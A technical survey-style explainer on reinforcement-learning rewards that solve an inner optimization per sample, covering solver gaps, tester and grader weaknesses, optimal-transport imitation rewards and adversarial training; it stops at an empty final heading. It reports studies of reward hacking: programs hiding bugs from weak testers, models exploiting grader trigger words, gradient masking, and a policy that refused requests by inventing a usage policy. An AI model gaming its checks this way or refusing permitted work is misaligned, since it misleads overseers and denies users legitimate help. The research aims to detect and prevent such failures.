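# Reward signals that require solving an inner optimization problem for each sample

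## How a reward can contain an optimization problem

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Getting the score, or reward, usually takes little computation. For example, a script compares an answer with an answer key, or a second network takes the output and returns a number. Some rewards, however, require solving, or trying to solve, a separate optimization problem for each output, such as finding its worst flaw or training a new model on it. The reward then depends on the result of that attempt.

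A correct program has to work on every input, but there are far too many inputs to try. To train a model that writes programs, trainers can use a critic, a second model that reads each program and searches for an input on which it will probably fail. A checker then runs the program on that input, and the reward is 0 if the program fails and 1 if it works. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained code-writing models this way, and also models that write biographies, where the critic looks for a false statement.

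The model in training is the policy, and each thing it outputs, here a program, is a sample. A policy gives every possible output some probability, and training shifts those probabilities towards outputs with high rewards. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, show how this works when the reward is expensive. Their policy was a small recurrent network that wrote descriptions of image classifiers, one design choice at a time. They built each classifier, trained it for 50 epochs and based the reward on its accuracy on 5,000 images that it had not trained on. Nobody can differentiate that accuracy with respect to, say, the height of a filter. They didn't need to, because they used REINFORCE, a standard rule for estimating which way to move the policy's weights $\theta$:

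$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x_k)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the samples in a batch, $R_k$ is the reward of sample $x_k$, and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. The only derivative is that of the log-probability the policy assigned to each sample, which comes from the policy network. The update makes a sample more likely if its reward is above $b$ and less likely if it is below. The reward enters only as a number, so it doesn't matter how long $R_k$ took to compute. The estimate is noisy because it uses the reward only at the samples drawn.

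### The general form

Call the sample $x$. The inner problem is to optimize some function $f(x,y)$ over $y$, where $y$ might be a failing input or a proof. The solver $A$ is the procedure that attempts this, for example gradient descent, proof search or fine-tuning. The solver settings $s$ are its budget, starting point, random seed, step size, time limit and penalties. The solver returns $y_A(x,s)$, and the reward is some function $g$ of that and the sample:

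$$r = g\big(x,\;y_A(x,s)\big)$$

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the ideal solution as $y^\star(x)\in\arg\min_y f(y;x)$, so each $x$ defines a separate optimization problem. Training uses the solution that the solver $A$ finds, which may be worse than the true optimum. The difference in objective value between the two is the solver gap.

There are three main kinds of solver besides critics. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) looked for the part of an image that a classifier depends on by learning a mask that blurs as little of the image as possible while making the classifier's score drop sharply. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to pose theorems and had another try to prove them in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs.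 In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a language model write study notes about a passage, fine-tuned the model on the notes, and then quizzed it without showing it the passage.

| Kind of solver | Sample $x$ | What $y$ is | Inner objective $f(x,y)$ | Solver $A$ and settings $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | A program | A test input | 1 if the program passes on $y$, 0 if it fails; minimize | Critic model; its weights, number of proposals | 1 if no failing input turned up, otherwise 0 |
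| Learned mask | An image | A mask over its pixels | Blurred area (weighted) plus the classifier's remaining score; minimize | Gradient descent; 300 steps, step size 0.1, starting mask, penalty weights | The value reached, or the size of the mask |
| Proof attempt | A theorem statement | A proof | 1 if Lean accepts $y$, otherwise 0; maximize | Prover model; eight attempts | Share of attempts that failed, but 0 if all failed or the theorem was too easy |
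| Fitted model | Study notes | Model weights | Prediction error of weights $y$ on the notes; minimize | Fine-tuning; starting weights, learning rate, epochs | Whether the new weights do better on the quiz |

In the mask row, Fong and Vedaldi were explaining an existing classifier and trained no policy. Their number becomes a reward only when someone trains a model to produce images, or classifiers, that score well on it. The same is true of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), where the search prunes a network's connections instead of an image's pixels. The size of the circuit that remains for a task measures how easy the network is to interpret.

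In the fine-tuning row, the solver lowers the prediction error on the notes, while the reward comes from quiz questions that play no part in $f$. A solver that pushed $f$ lower could easily get a worse quiz score by memorizing the wording, which is why the general form keeps $g$ separate from $f$. The boundary between $x$ and $s$ can also blur. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, Zweiger and colleagues let the policy's output set the solver's learning rate and number of epochs.

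### What falls outside the definition

A fixed reward model is a network that developers train once, usually on human preferences, and then run on each sample in a single forward pass. The only optimization happens in training, which finishes before the model scores any samples. An amortized solver, which predicts $y$ in one pass instead of searching for it, comes closer to solving an optimization problem for each sample, because there is still an $f$ to check the prediction against.

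A rule-based checker, such as a fixed list of unit tests, does no search either. Some systems combine a checker with a search. In *Code-A1* (2026), a second model is trained to write tests that expose a program's defects. When past failures exist, the program's reward is the average of its pass rate on these new tests and its pass rate on stored tests from those failures. The stored tests serve as the checker and the new ones as the search. *ATGen* (2025) uses search to produce training material, not to compute the reward. Its policy writes tests, and a code model searches for wrong programs that pass the current ones. Scoring a test only requires running it against a correct program and a buggy one.

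Bilevel training is harder to distinguish from a per-sample inner optimization, because it also has an outer problem whose objective depends on the solution to an inner one. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, describe learning from human feedback as a bilevel problem. The outer level adjusts a reward function until it predicts which of two behaviours people prefer, and the inner level finds the best policy for that reward function. A single inner solution, the policy, is used for every comparison in the data, whereas a per-sample reward requires solving a thousand inner problems for a batch of a thousand outputs.

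Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) study an intermediate case in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*. A leader makes one decision, such as setting a tax rate, and many households each respond by solving their own planning problem. They note that this variety disappears in standard learning from human feedback. Even in the tax example, though, the inner problems differ only because the households differ, and the policy doesn't generate the households.

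The updates also differ. Bilevel methods generally need a hypergradient, the derivative of the outer objective accounting for how the inner solution changes with the outer variables. The usual formula for it contains a matrix of second derivatives, which Saxena and colleagues avoid because it scales badly to large networks. REINFORCE doesn't need this matrix because it doesn't differentiate the reward.

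The policy itself can also become an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that runs its own search when it chooses an output. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a fairly concrete case in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Although its training included no built-in planner, the network stores future moves in particular channels of its memory, extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and retracts the last few steps when a path hits an obstacle. Wiping the stored values in the 59 channels that carry plans cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network searches to choose its moves, but scoring the result takes no search, because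 the board shows whether the boxes are on the targets. In Zoph and Le's work, the optimization was in the reward instead. Their policy had just two layers of 35 units, but computing each reward required training a classifier, which could take hours.

### Borderline cases

A useful test is whether $f$ can be defined without the solver. If so, someone can swap in a stronger solver and verify that it does better on $f$. Otherwise, there is no true optimum for the solver to fall short of.

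A critic that trains alongside the policy also qualifies. Training changes $A$, but not whether the program fails on a given input. Even if the critic just writes down a guess instead of searching, that guess is an attempt at the inner problem, because the checker evaluates it against $f$. Rewards do go out of date, because a program that earned a 1 early in training might earn a 0 from a later critic. Zweiger and colleagues have the same issue in another form, because their fine-tuning starts from the policy's current weights. They recompute rewards with the current model and treat each reward as a constant when they take the gradient.

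The solve rate in Bailey and colleagues is harder to classify. Each of the eight proof attempts is an inner problem with a checkable answer, but their average is not. More attempts would bring the average closer to the prover's own success rate, which depends on both the theorem and the prover, but the average would still not measure whether the theorem is provable. The reward is highest, at 7/8, for a theorem that the prover proves exactly once in eight tries, so a better prover would change which theorems earn the highest reward. This is deliberate, because the theorems are meant to teach this particular prover. The full reward also includes a quality score from a third model and a cutoff for "too easy" that depends on the rest of the batch. It seems right to count this as a reward with an inner problem, as long as nobody reads the average as an estimate of an optimum.

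A judge that reasons at length before giving a score fails the test, even though it looks the most like a search, because no $f$ exists outside the judge's opinion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against judges that wrote up to 4,096 tokens before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. These judges used as much compute as a solver would. Serving them took four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as training the policy. One policy learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and declare the refusal appropriate. A much larger judge, used as the gold standard, also gave these answers high scores. If the answer had been a program, a single failing input would have proved it wrong. A judge whose reasoning ended by identifying a specific, checkable flaw would be a critic, and would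 pass the test.

### Why anyone accepts the trouble

The main reason is that some properties are best or worst cases by definition. "No input breaks this program" is a statement about all inputs, and Wu and colleagues start from the observation that such a statement is the same thing as a minimum:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[f(x,y)=1 \text{ for all } y\big]=\min_{y} f(x,y)$$

where $f(x,y)$ is 1 if program $x$ handles input $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. An average over a fixed test set measures something else. A program that crashes on one input in a million will have a nearly perfect average and a minimum of zero. "This theorem has a proof" is a maximum in the same way, and "the classifier relies on this patch" is a claim about the smallest region whose removal changes its answer. "A student learns from these notes" depends on how well the student does after its training has fitted it to them, and the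 surest way to find out is to train one.

Searching for errors can also take fewer checks than checking everything. Checking everything is possible for a biography, which contains a finite number of facts, but not for a program. In their largest biography experiment, Wu and colleagues had the critic pick out suspicious facts, which took about 77,000 checks, against about 439,000 for a method that checked every fact. Their policy was also slightly more accurate (88.9% of its facts were correct, against 86.7%).

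These properties differ in whether a successful search produces a witness, an object that settles the question however the solver found it. A proof that Lean accepts is a witness, and so is an input that crashes the program. The claim that no input breaks the program has no such witness. The program is rewarded because one solver, with a particular budget, failed to find a breaking input, so it will be rewarded more often when the solver is weak.

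## The gap between the true optimum and what the solver returns

When the inner problem is to minimize $f(x,y)$, as in the search for an input that breaks program $x$, the true optimum and the returned value are

$$v^\star(x)=\min_y f(x,y),\qquad \hat v(x,s)=f\big(x,\,y_A(x,s)\big)$$

The solver gap is $\delta(x,s)=\hat v(x,s)-v^\star(x)$. It can't be negative, because the solver's answer is one of the candidates over which the minimum is taken. For a maximization, such as a proof search, the gap is $v^\star-\hat v$, which can't be negative either. A search can therefore miss a failing input, but any failing input it returns is real as long as the checker evaluates $f$ correctly.

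If a tester finds a failing input, the true optimum is certainly 0. If it finds none, it returns 1, but the true optimum could still be 0 unless the tester tried every possible input. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives the same warning about searches for wrong answers that an automatic grader accepts. Finding none shows only that there were none among the generated cases.

### What training pushes on

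Let $r^\star(x)=g(x,y^\star(x))$ be the reward that a perfect solver would produce. The actual reward is that plus a gap term:

$$r(x,s)=r^\star(x)+\Delta(x,s),\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r^\star]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$$

REINFORCE receives only the sum of the true optimum and the gap term, so a program that scores 1 because it is correct produces the same kind of update as one that scores 1 because the tester missed its bug. The gap term's effect on training depends on whether the reward is given when the search finds something or when it fails to.

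Suppose the policy earns reward when the search fails, as when a program is rewarded because a tester finds no bug. Then $\Delta=\delta\ge 0$, so the reward can be too high but never too low. The policy can raise its reward by writing correct programs or by making failures hard to find. For example, a classifier trained against a single-step gradient attack can learn to make that step useless while staying vulnerable to attacks with more steps.

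If the reward comes when the search succeeds, the sign flips and $\Delta=-\delta\le 0$. A model rewarded for provable conjectures never gets credit for a proof that doesn't exist, but it loses credit for true theorems whose proofs the solver misses. Training therefore favours conjectures whose proofs are easy to find, and the model can end up proposing only trivial ones. Similarly, if a network is rewarded for having a small circuit and the pruning procedure misses that circuit, the network scores no better than one that has no small circuit.

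Some rewards are highest when the search succeeds only some of the time. In the scheme of Bailey and colleagues, a theorem earns the share of eight proof attempts that failed, or nothing if all eight failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, and we leave aside their quality score and their cutoff for easy theorems, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

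This peaks at about 0.65, when $p$ is about 26%. A theorem at the edge of the prover's ability might have that success rate, but so might an easy theorem whose awkward notation makes the prover fail three times out of four. Both get the same reward, so the policy can gain by producing either kind.

The gap term can be positive or negative when the reward and the inner objective are different functions, as with the study notes and the quiz.

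### A worked example

Suppose a tester draws 100 random inputs, and the program earns a reward of 1 if it handles all of them correctly. If each input independently has probability $q$ of making the program fail, the program earns the reward with probability $(1-q)^{100}$.

| Program | Users' inputs that fail | Tester's draws that fail | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 1% | 37% |
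| Half of the failures fixed | 0.5% | 0.5% | 61% |
| Same failures, on inputs the tester rarely draws | 1% | 0.1% | 90% |

Fixing half of the failures raises the expected reward by 24 points, while moving all of them to inputs that the tester rarely draws raises it by 54 points without helping users. The policy needs no information about the tester for this to happen, because programs whose bugs affect rarely tested inputs pass more often, and each update makes similar programs more likely.

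All three programs have a true optimum of 0 because each fails on some input, so their entire expected reward comes from the gap, including the 24 points for a real improvement. Some of the gap is therefore useful, since a perfect solver would give all three programs 0 and the policy would learn nothing from fixing half of its bugs. But the gap depends on how often the program fails on the tester's inputs, which may differ from the ones users send.

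More draws help, but slowly. The tester needs about 300 draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure in the original program, and about 3,000 for the same chance with the program whose failures were relocated.

### When training exploits the gap

The argument that training will exploit the gap has three premises:

1. The gap differs from sample to sample.
2. The policy can influence it.
3. Influencing it is easier than improving the true value.

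Most of the direct evidence comes from flawed graders rather than solvers. The same decomposition applies to graders, with the grader's error as $\Delta$, but applying the results to solvers is an inference.

A gap that is the same for every sample doesn't affect training, since REINFORCE subtracts the average reward. A varying gap can also be harmless if it leaves the ranking of samples mostly intact. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter language model, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that decided it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could find these features by enumeration. They trained the policy against various degraded graders for 150 steps and recorded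 the true reward of every output.

One grader used an outdated copy of the rules that was missing one rule. Its scores were far too low, at 0.62 and 0.46 by the end of two runs, but the true reward on new rule sets reached 0.88 and 0.84. Policies trained on the exact reward reached 0.84 and 0.91. The outdated grader still nearly always ranked pairs of explanations correctly, and the update depends mostly on that ranking.

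Another grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for extra ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The grader's score rose to 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. For the same amount of ranking error, graders that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too low. A second implementation also found that scoring too high did more damage, but its interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If this carries over to solvers, rewarding failed searches is riskier than rewarding successful ones, because only a failed search can make the reward too high.

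The policy also has limited influence over the gap. It can't affect random errors, and it can't learn to exploit an error that its samples never trigger, because REINFORCE uses only the rewards of sampled outputs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals using graders with deliberately introduced errors. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. Errors that the model could trigger did much more harm. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model started writing code-like text with an invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving.

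In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 0.6% with the trigger "python" and 64.3% with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. They add that the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because outputs containing it didn't score far enough above average. How often the model produced the trigger before training also mattered.

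A random tester makes both kinds of error. It draws its 100 inputs by chance, and the policy can't learn to influence which ones it gets. But the probability that a bug escapes all 100 draws depends on the program, so the policy can change it.

The most doubtful premise is that influencing the gap is easier than improving the true value. Even with a weak tester, the surest way to pass may be to write a correct program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment comparing two rewards for training on short Python problems. One used the roughly three tests that come with each problem, and the other used about a hundred extra tests. A random tester with a fixed seed amounts to a fixed list of tests, so this is close to comparing a small search budget with a large one.

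The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points throughout training. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs in the main runs that had earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and found that about half had real bugs. But the share of such programs didn't grow over 400 training steps, or in a run continued to 800. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. On new problems, the model trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 points ahead of the one trained with the weak tests, and the data ruled out a lead of more than about 0.75. All of these models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

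Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on medical questions with a language model as grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they found both real improvement and growing exploitation. The rate at which a weak grader gave undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, for policies of three sizes. On an outside benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with a stronger grader kept improving.

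Both results make sense if, as training goes on, influencing the gap becomes easier relative to fixing ordinary mistakes. There are plenty of these mistakes to fix early in training, but fewer later, and the remaining ones may also be harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Alternatively, language-model graders may be easier to fool than tests. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation applies. Either way, a short run with no sign of exploitation is weak evidence that a longer run will show none.

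### Solver quirks and specification errors

A solver quirk is a regularity in how the solver succeeds or fails that doesn't reflect the true optimum. When the solver is a program tester, moving bugs to inputs it rarely tries exploits such a quirk. A tester that drew from other inputs would not have the same quirk, and a perfect tester would find the bugs and give the program a reward of 0. A specification error is a fault in the inner problem itself, so the reward would be wrong even with a perfect solver.

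A proof can have a specification error even when the checker is exact. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, but as Gupta and Joshi point out, that statement may not express the intended problem. An audit they cite reports 4,833 findings across five collections of formal problems, including vacuous statements and unprovable ones. A better prover would not correct these statements, though it would prove more of the vacuous ones.

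Rescoring the same samples with a stronger solver helps separate solver quirks from specification errors. An unearned reward that disappears came from a quirk, while one that survives every stronger solver probably came from the specification. But a well-behaved solver can make a reward look trustworthy even when its specification is wrong, and imitation learning has a good example.

### Optimal-transport rewards

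In imitation learning, a robot learns a task from an expert's demonstration, often just a video, without a hand-written reward. One way to get a reward is to compare each of the robot's attempts with the demonstration. Each attempt is a sample, and the inner problem is to match its frames to the expert's so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible.

Say the attempt has $T$ frames and the demonstration has $T'$. A fixed image network turns each frame into a vector, and $C_{ij}$ measures how much frame $i$ of the attempt differs from frame $j$ of the demonstration, usually as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. A transport plan $\mu$ says how much of each frame to match with each other frame. The best plan solves

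$$\mu^\star=\arg\min_{\mu\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,\mu_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\mu_{ij}=\tfrac1T,\quad \sum_i\mu_{ij}=\tfrac1{T'}$$

so every frame of the attempt carries equal weight, and so does every frame of the demonstration. The reward at step $i$ is the negative cost of matching that frame, $r_i=-\sum_j C_{ij}\mu^\star_{ij}$. The robot has to finish its attempt before any step gets a reward. Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, note that the same action in the same state can earn quite different rewards in different attempts, because the plan depends on all the other frames.

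This is a linear program, a convex problem with no bad local minima, but solving it exactly is slow for long sequences. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made it fast by subtracting $\frac1\lambda h(\mu)$ from the cost, where $h(\mu)=-\sum_{i,j}\mu_{ij}\log\mu_{ij}$ is the entropy of the plan. This favours plans that spread their weight, and it makes the problem strictly convex, so that it has exactly one solution. That solution always has the form $\mu_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,v_j$, which leaves only the scaling factors $u_i$ and $v_j$ to find. The computation, called the Sinkhorn algorithm, goes as follows:

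1. Fill a matrix with the entries $e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}$, which are large where two frames look alike.
2. Multiply each row by whatever factor makes it sum to $1/T$.
3. Multiply each column by whatever factor makes it sum to $1/T'$. This usually upsets the row sums a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrix stops changing. The result is the plan.

The smoothed plan never has a lower transport cost than the best unsmoothed one, so the error is one-sided here too. On images of handwritten digits, Cuturi found that the smoothed cost stayed about 10% above the exact one even for large $\lambda$. But trainers can shrink this gap as far as they like, which few inner problems allow. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proves that the same iterations can approximate the exact cost in time nearly proportional to the number of entries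 in the cost matrix. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such guarantees require choosing $\lambda$ and the stopping rule to suit the desired accuracy, and that a very large $\lambda$ makes the iterations slow and numerically fragile.

The reward ignores the order of events. Shuffling the frames of an attempt shuffles the rows of $C$. Shuffling the rows of the plan in the same way gives another valid plan at the same cost, because every row has the same required sum. The minimum and the total reward therefore stay the same. The entropy doesn't depend on the order of the rows either, so the smoothed version has the same fault at every $\lambda$.

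*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the expert stays in one state for two frames and then moves to a second state, so the demonstration is $(o_1,o_1,o_2)$. A robot that moves to the second state and then goes back produces $(o_1,o_2,o_1)$. The optimal transport plan matches each $o_1$ with an $o_1$ and the $o_2$ with the $o_2$ at zero cost, so the robot gets the highest possible reward even though it ends in the wrong state. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which visiting all the subgoals in reverse order earns the same reward as a perfect attempt.

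In Fu and colleagues' example, the solver found the true optimum, so the solver gap is zero. The error is in the specification, and the only way to fix it is to change the inner problem.

### Putting time back into the problem

Dynamic time warping, an older method for aligning sequences, matches the first frame to the first and the last to the last, and never lets the match run backwards, which rules out the reversed attempt. But it doesn't limit how many of the robot's frames can match a single subgoal. Huey and colleagues show that a robot can therefore stay at an intermediate subgoal until the last few frames and score as well as one that completes every subgoal.

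Fu and colleagues kept optimal transport and made two changes. They compared short runs of consecutive frames instead of single frames, and they allowed matches only between frames at nearly the same time step:

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |i-j|\le k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $k$ sets how far apart in time two matched frames can be. On nine simulated robot tasks, with two expert videos for each, the average success rate was 61.1%, compared with 35.9% for the best earlier method tested.

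Fu and colleagues' correction assumes that the robot and the expert move at about the same speed. When the demonstration pauses or speeds up, a slow robot that never reaches the later subgoals can get a higher reward than one that finishes the task. Huey and colleagues tested this by speeding up most of each demonstration by a factor of five to ten. Averaged over ten tasks, Fu and colleagues' reward produced only 11% of the expert's return, compared with 4% for plain optimal transport and 1% for dynamic time warping. A crude rule that counted a subgoal as done once the robot came close enough reached 16%.

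Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA, asks instead whether the robot has covered all the subgoals in the right order. Let $S_{t,j}=e^{-\lambda d(o_t,\tilde o_j)}$ score how closely the robot's frame at time $t$ resembles frame $j$ of the demonstration, where $d$ is the distance between the two frames. Write $K_{t,j}$ for the coverage of the first $j$ frames by time $t$. Then

$$K_{t,j}=\max\big(S_{t,j}\,K_{t,j-1},\;K_{t-1,j}\big)$$

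Either the robot has covered all but the last of those frames and is now at the last one, or it had already covered them all one step earlier. The reward at time $t$ is the robot's coverage of every frame except the final one, multiplied by how closely it matches the final frame at time $t$.

This is still an inner optimization problem, because the unrolled formula finds the best moment for each subgoal, subject to those moments being in order. Filling in the table solves it exactly, so there is no solver gap, and optimal transport has almost none. The two methods differ in what the solver optimizes, and the average return rose to 50% of the expert's.

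Even so, solving the inner problem correctly didn't guarantee that the policy would learn the task. In one task, the robot has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. When trained on ORCA alone, the robot pushed the bottle without the stick. Its arm started near the stick, so it got partial credit on the early subgoals, and it made up the rest on the later ones. Using the stick would have scored higher, so the outer training had settled on a suboptimal strategy. Huey and colleagues avoided this by first training the robot on Fu and colleagues' reward, which pushed it to spend equal time on each subgoal, and then switching to ORCA.

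## Rewards from adversarial search

An adversarial search looks for the input on which a model does worst, and training then scores the model on that input. Unlike the random tester in the earlier example, which drew inputs without examining the program, an adversarial search uses the model to choose inputs, so it can find failures that random draws would almost never hit.

The cleanest evidence about this kind of training comes from image classifiers, because their inner problem is exactly defined and researchers can run a stronger solver at any point in training to see what the training solver misses. Classifiers don't learn by reinforcement learning, though. Gradient descent adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The outer learner is therefore a classifier rather than a policy, and its loss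 acts as a negative reward.

The failures here are adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. Write $x$ for the original image, $c$ for its correct label, $y$ for the altered image and $L_\theta(y,c)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$. Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{\|y-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_\theta(y,c)\Big]$$

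The condition under the maximum means that no colour value in the image changes by more than $\epsilon$. A common limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The maximum is the inner problem, and it is solved separately for each image. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how trainers usually alternate between the two levels. They hold the weights fixed while searching for a $y$ with a high loss for each image, then hold those images fixed while updating the weights. A search that falls short of the maximum underestimates the loss, so the error can only make the learner look better than it is.

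### One-step and many-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attempts the inner problem in a single step. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L_\theta(y,c)\approx L_\theta(x,c)+\nabla_x L_\theta(x,c)\cdot(y-x)$$

To make the right-hand side as large as possible, each colour value should move as far as the limit allows, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$y_{\text{FGSM}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_\theta(x,c)\big)$$

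If the loss really were linear, this would be the true optimum. The solver gap comes entirely from the curvature of the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

1. Start from a random image $y_0$ within the limit around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every colour value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
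3. If any value is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. PGD-10 does so ten times.

Because PGD takes a new gradient at every step, it can follow a curved surface. It is still a local search, so it doesn't guarantee finding the maximum either. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) estimates that training with PGD takes up to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, so people keep trying to make the one-step attack work.

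### Two ways to lower the loss

A flexible enough network can bring the FGSM loss close to zero in two ways, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out. It can become robust, so that no image within the limit has a high loss. Or its loss can curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there is a poor guide to where the errors are. In that case

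$$L_\theta(y_{\text{FGSM}},c)\ll\max_{\|y-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_\theta(y,c)$$

and the errors remain, but the one-step search misses them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues compared it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers didn't intend.

They found it in a version of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, that an earlier team had trained against a close relative of FGSM. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached. On the adversarially trained version, it reached 7%. The gradients were larger than before, but the one-step and many-step attacks now changed the images in almost unrelated ways.

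Attacks computed on one network often work on another, so they can be used to distinguish a robust network from one that only makes the search for attacks less effective. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of the images made with its own gradients, but 36.3% of those made with the gradients of a different, ordinary network. A robust network would not do better against an attacker who has its weights than against one who doesn't. The images made with the trained network's gradients were also easier for other networks. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those made from the ordinary Inception v3.

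The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, so it has no term for weakening the attack, but training still produced gradient masking. REINFORCE doesn't differentiate through the solver either, but that alone won't prevent a similar problem in reinforcement learning.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, compared the FGSM and PGD attacks during a single-step adversarial training run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After 4,000 updates, the two attacks reached about the same loss. After 60,000, PGD reached a much higher loss than FGSM, and the loss surface had become sharply curved near the images. When they trained the same kind of network against PGD, the two attacks reached similar losses throughout.

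### Catastrophic overfitting

When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, its accuracy against FGSM jumped at about epoch 13 while its accuracy against PGD-10 collapsed. This sudden change is called catastrophic overfitting, and it rarely reverses by itself.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a training run that used FGSM from a random starting point. At its best, the network classified 34% of test images correctly under FGSM and 26% under PGD-10. By the end of training, accuracy had risen to 77% under FGSM but fallen to 0% under PGD-10, so testing only with FGSM, a one-step attack, would have suggested a large improvement.

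Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli mapped the network's decisions around individual images. After the collapse, there was a new boundary along the direction of the FGSM step, and small steps in that direction fooled the network more often than full-length ones. FGSM always takes the full-length step, so it missed these errors. They also trained against a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates how far away the nearest wrong answer is and moves about that far. Training collapsed there too, but it exploited a different weakness, one specific to that solver. No such boundary appeared, and the attack's steps became too short to do any harm.

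Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse by saving an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of past weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy against PGD-10 fell by about three quarters. On this account, the network collapses because its weights drift and the loss is too flat in that direction to pull them back, not because collapsing lowers the loss by much. The third premise in the previous section, that influencing the gap is easier than improving the true value, would then be stronger than necessary, since a solver that can't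 distinguish good weights from bad ones may be enough.

Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse differently. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes to an image, and they found that after a collapse these changes contain patterns that differ from class to class. The network can then recognize the class from the attack, much as a network with a backdoor responds to a hidden trigger. In their runs, collapsed networks classified attacked training images at least as accurately as the originals. Both explanations may be right, since Pan's is about why the weights move and Zhao's is about how the network classifies afterward.

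### Remedies and how well they hold up

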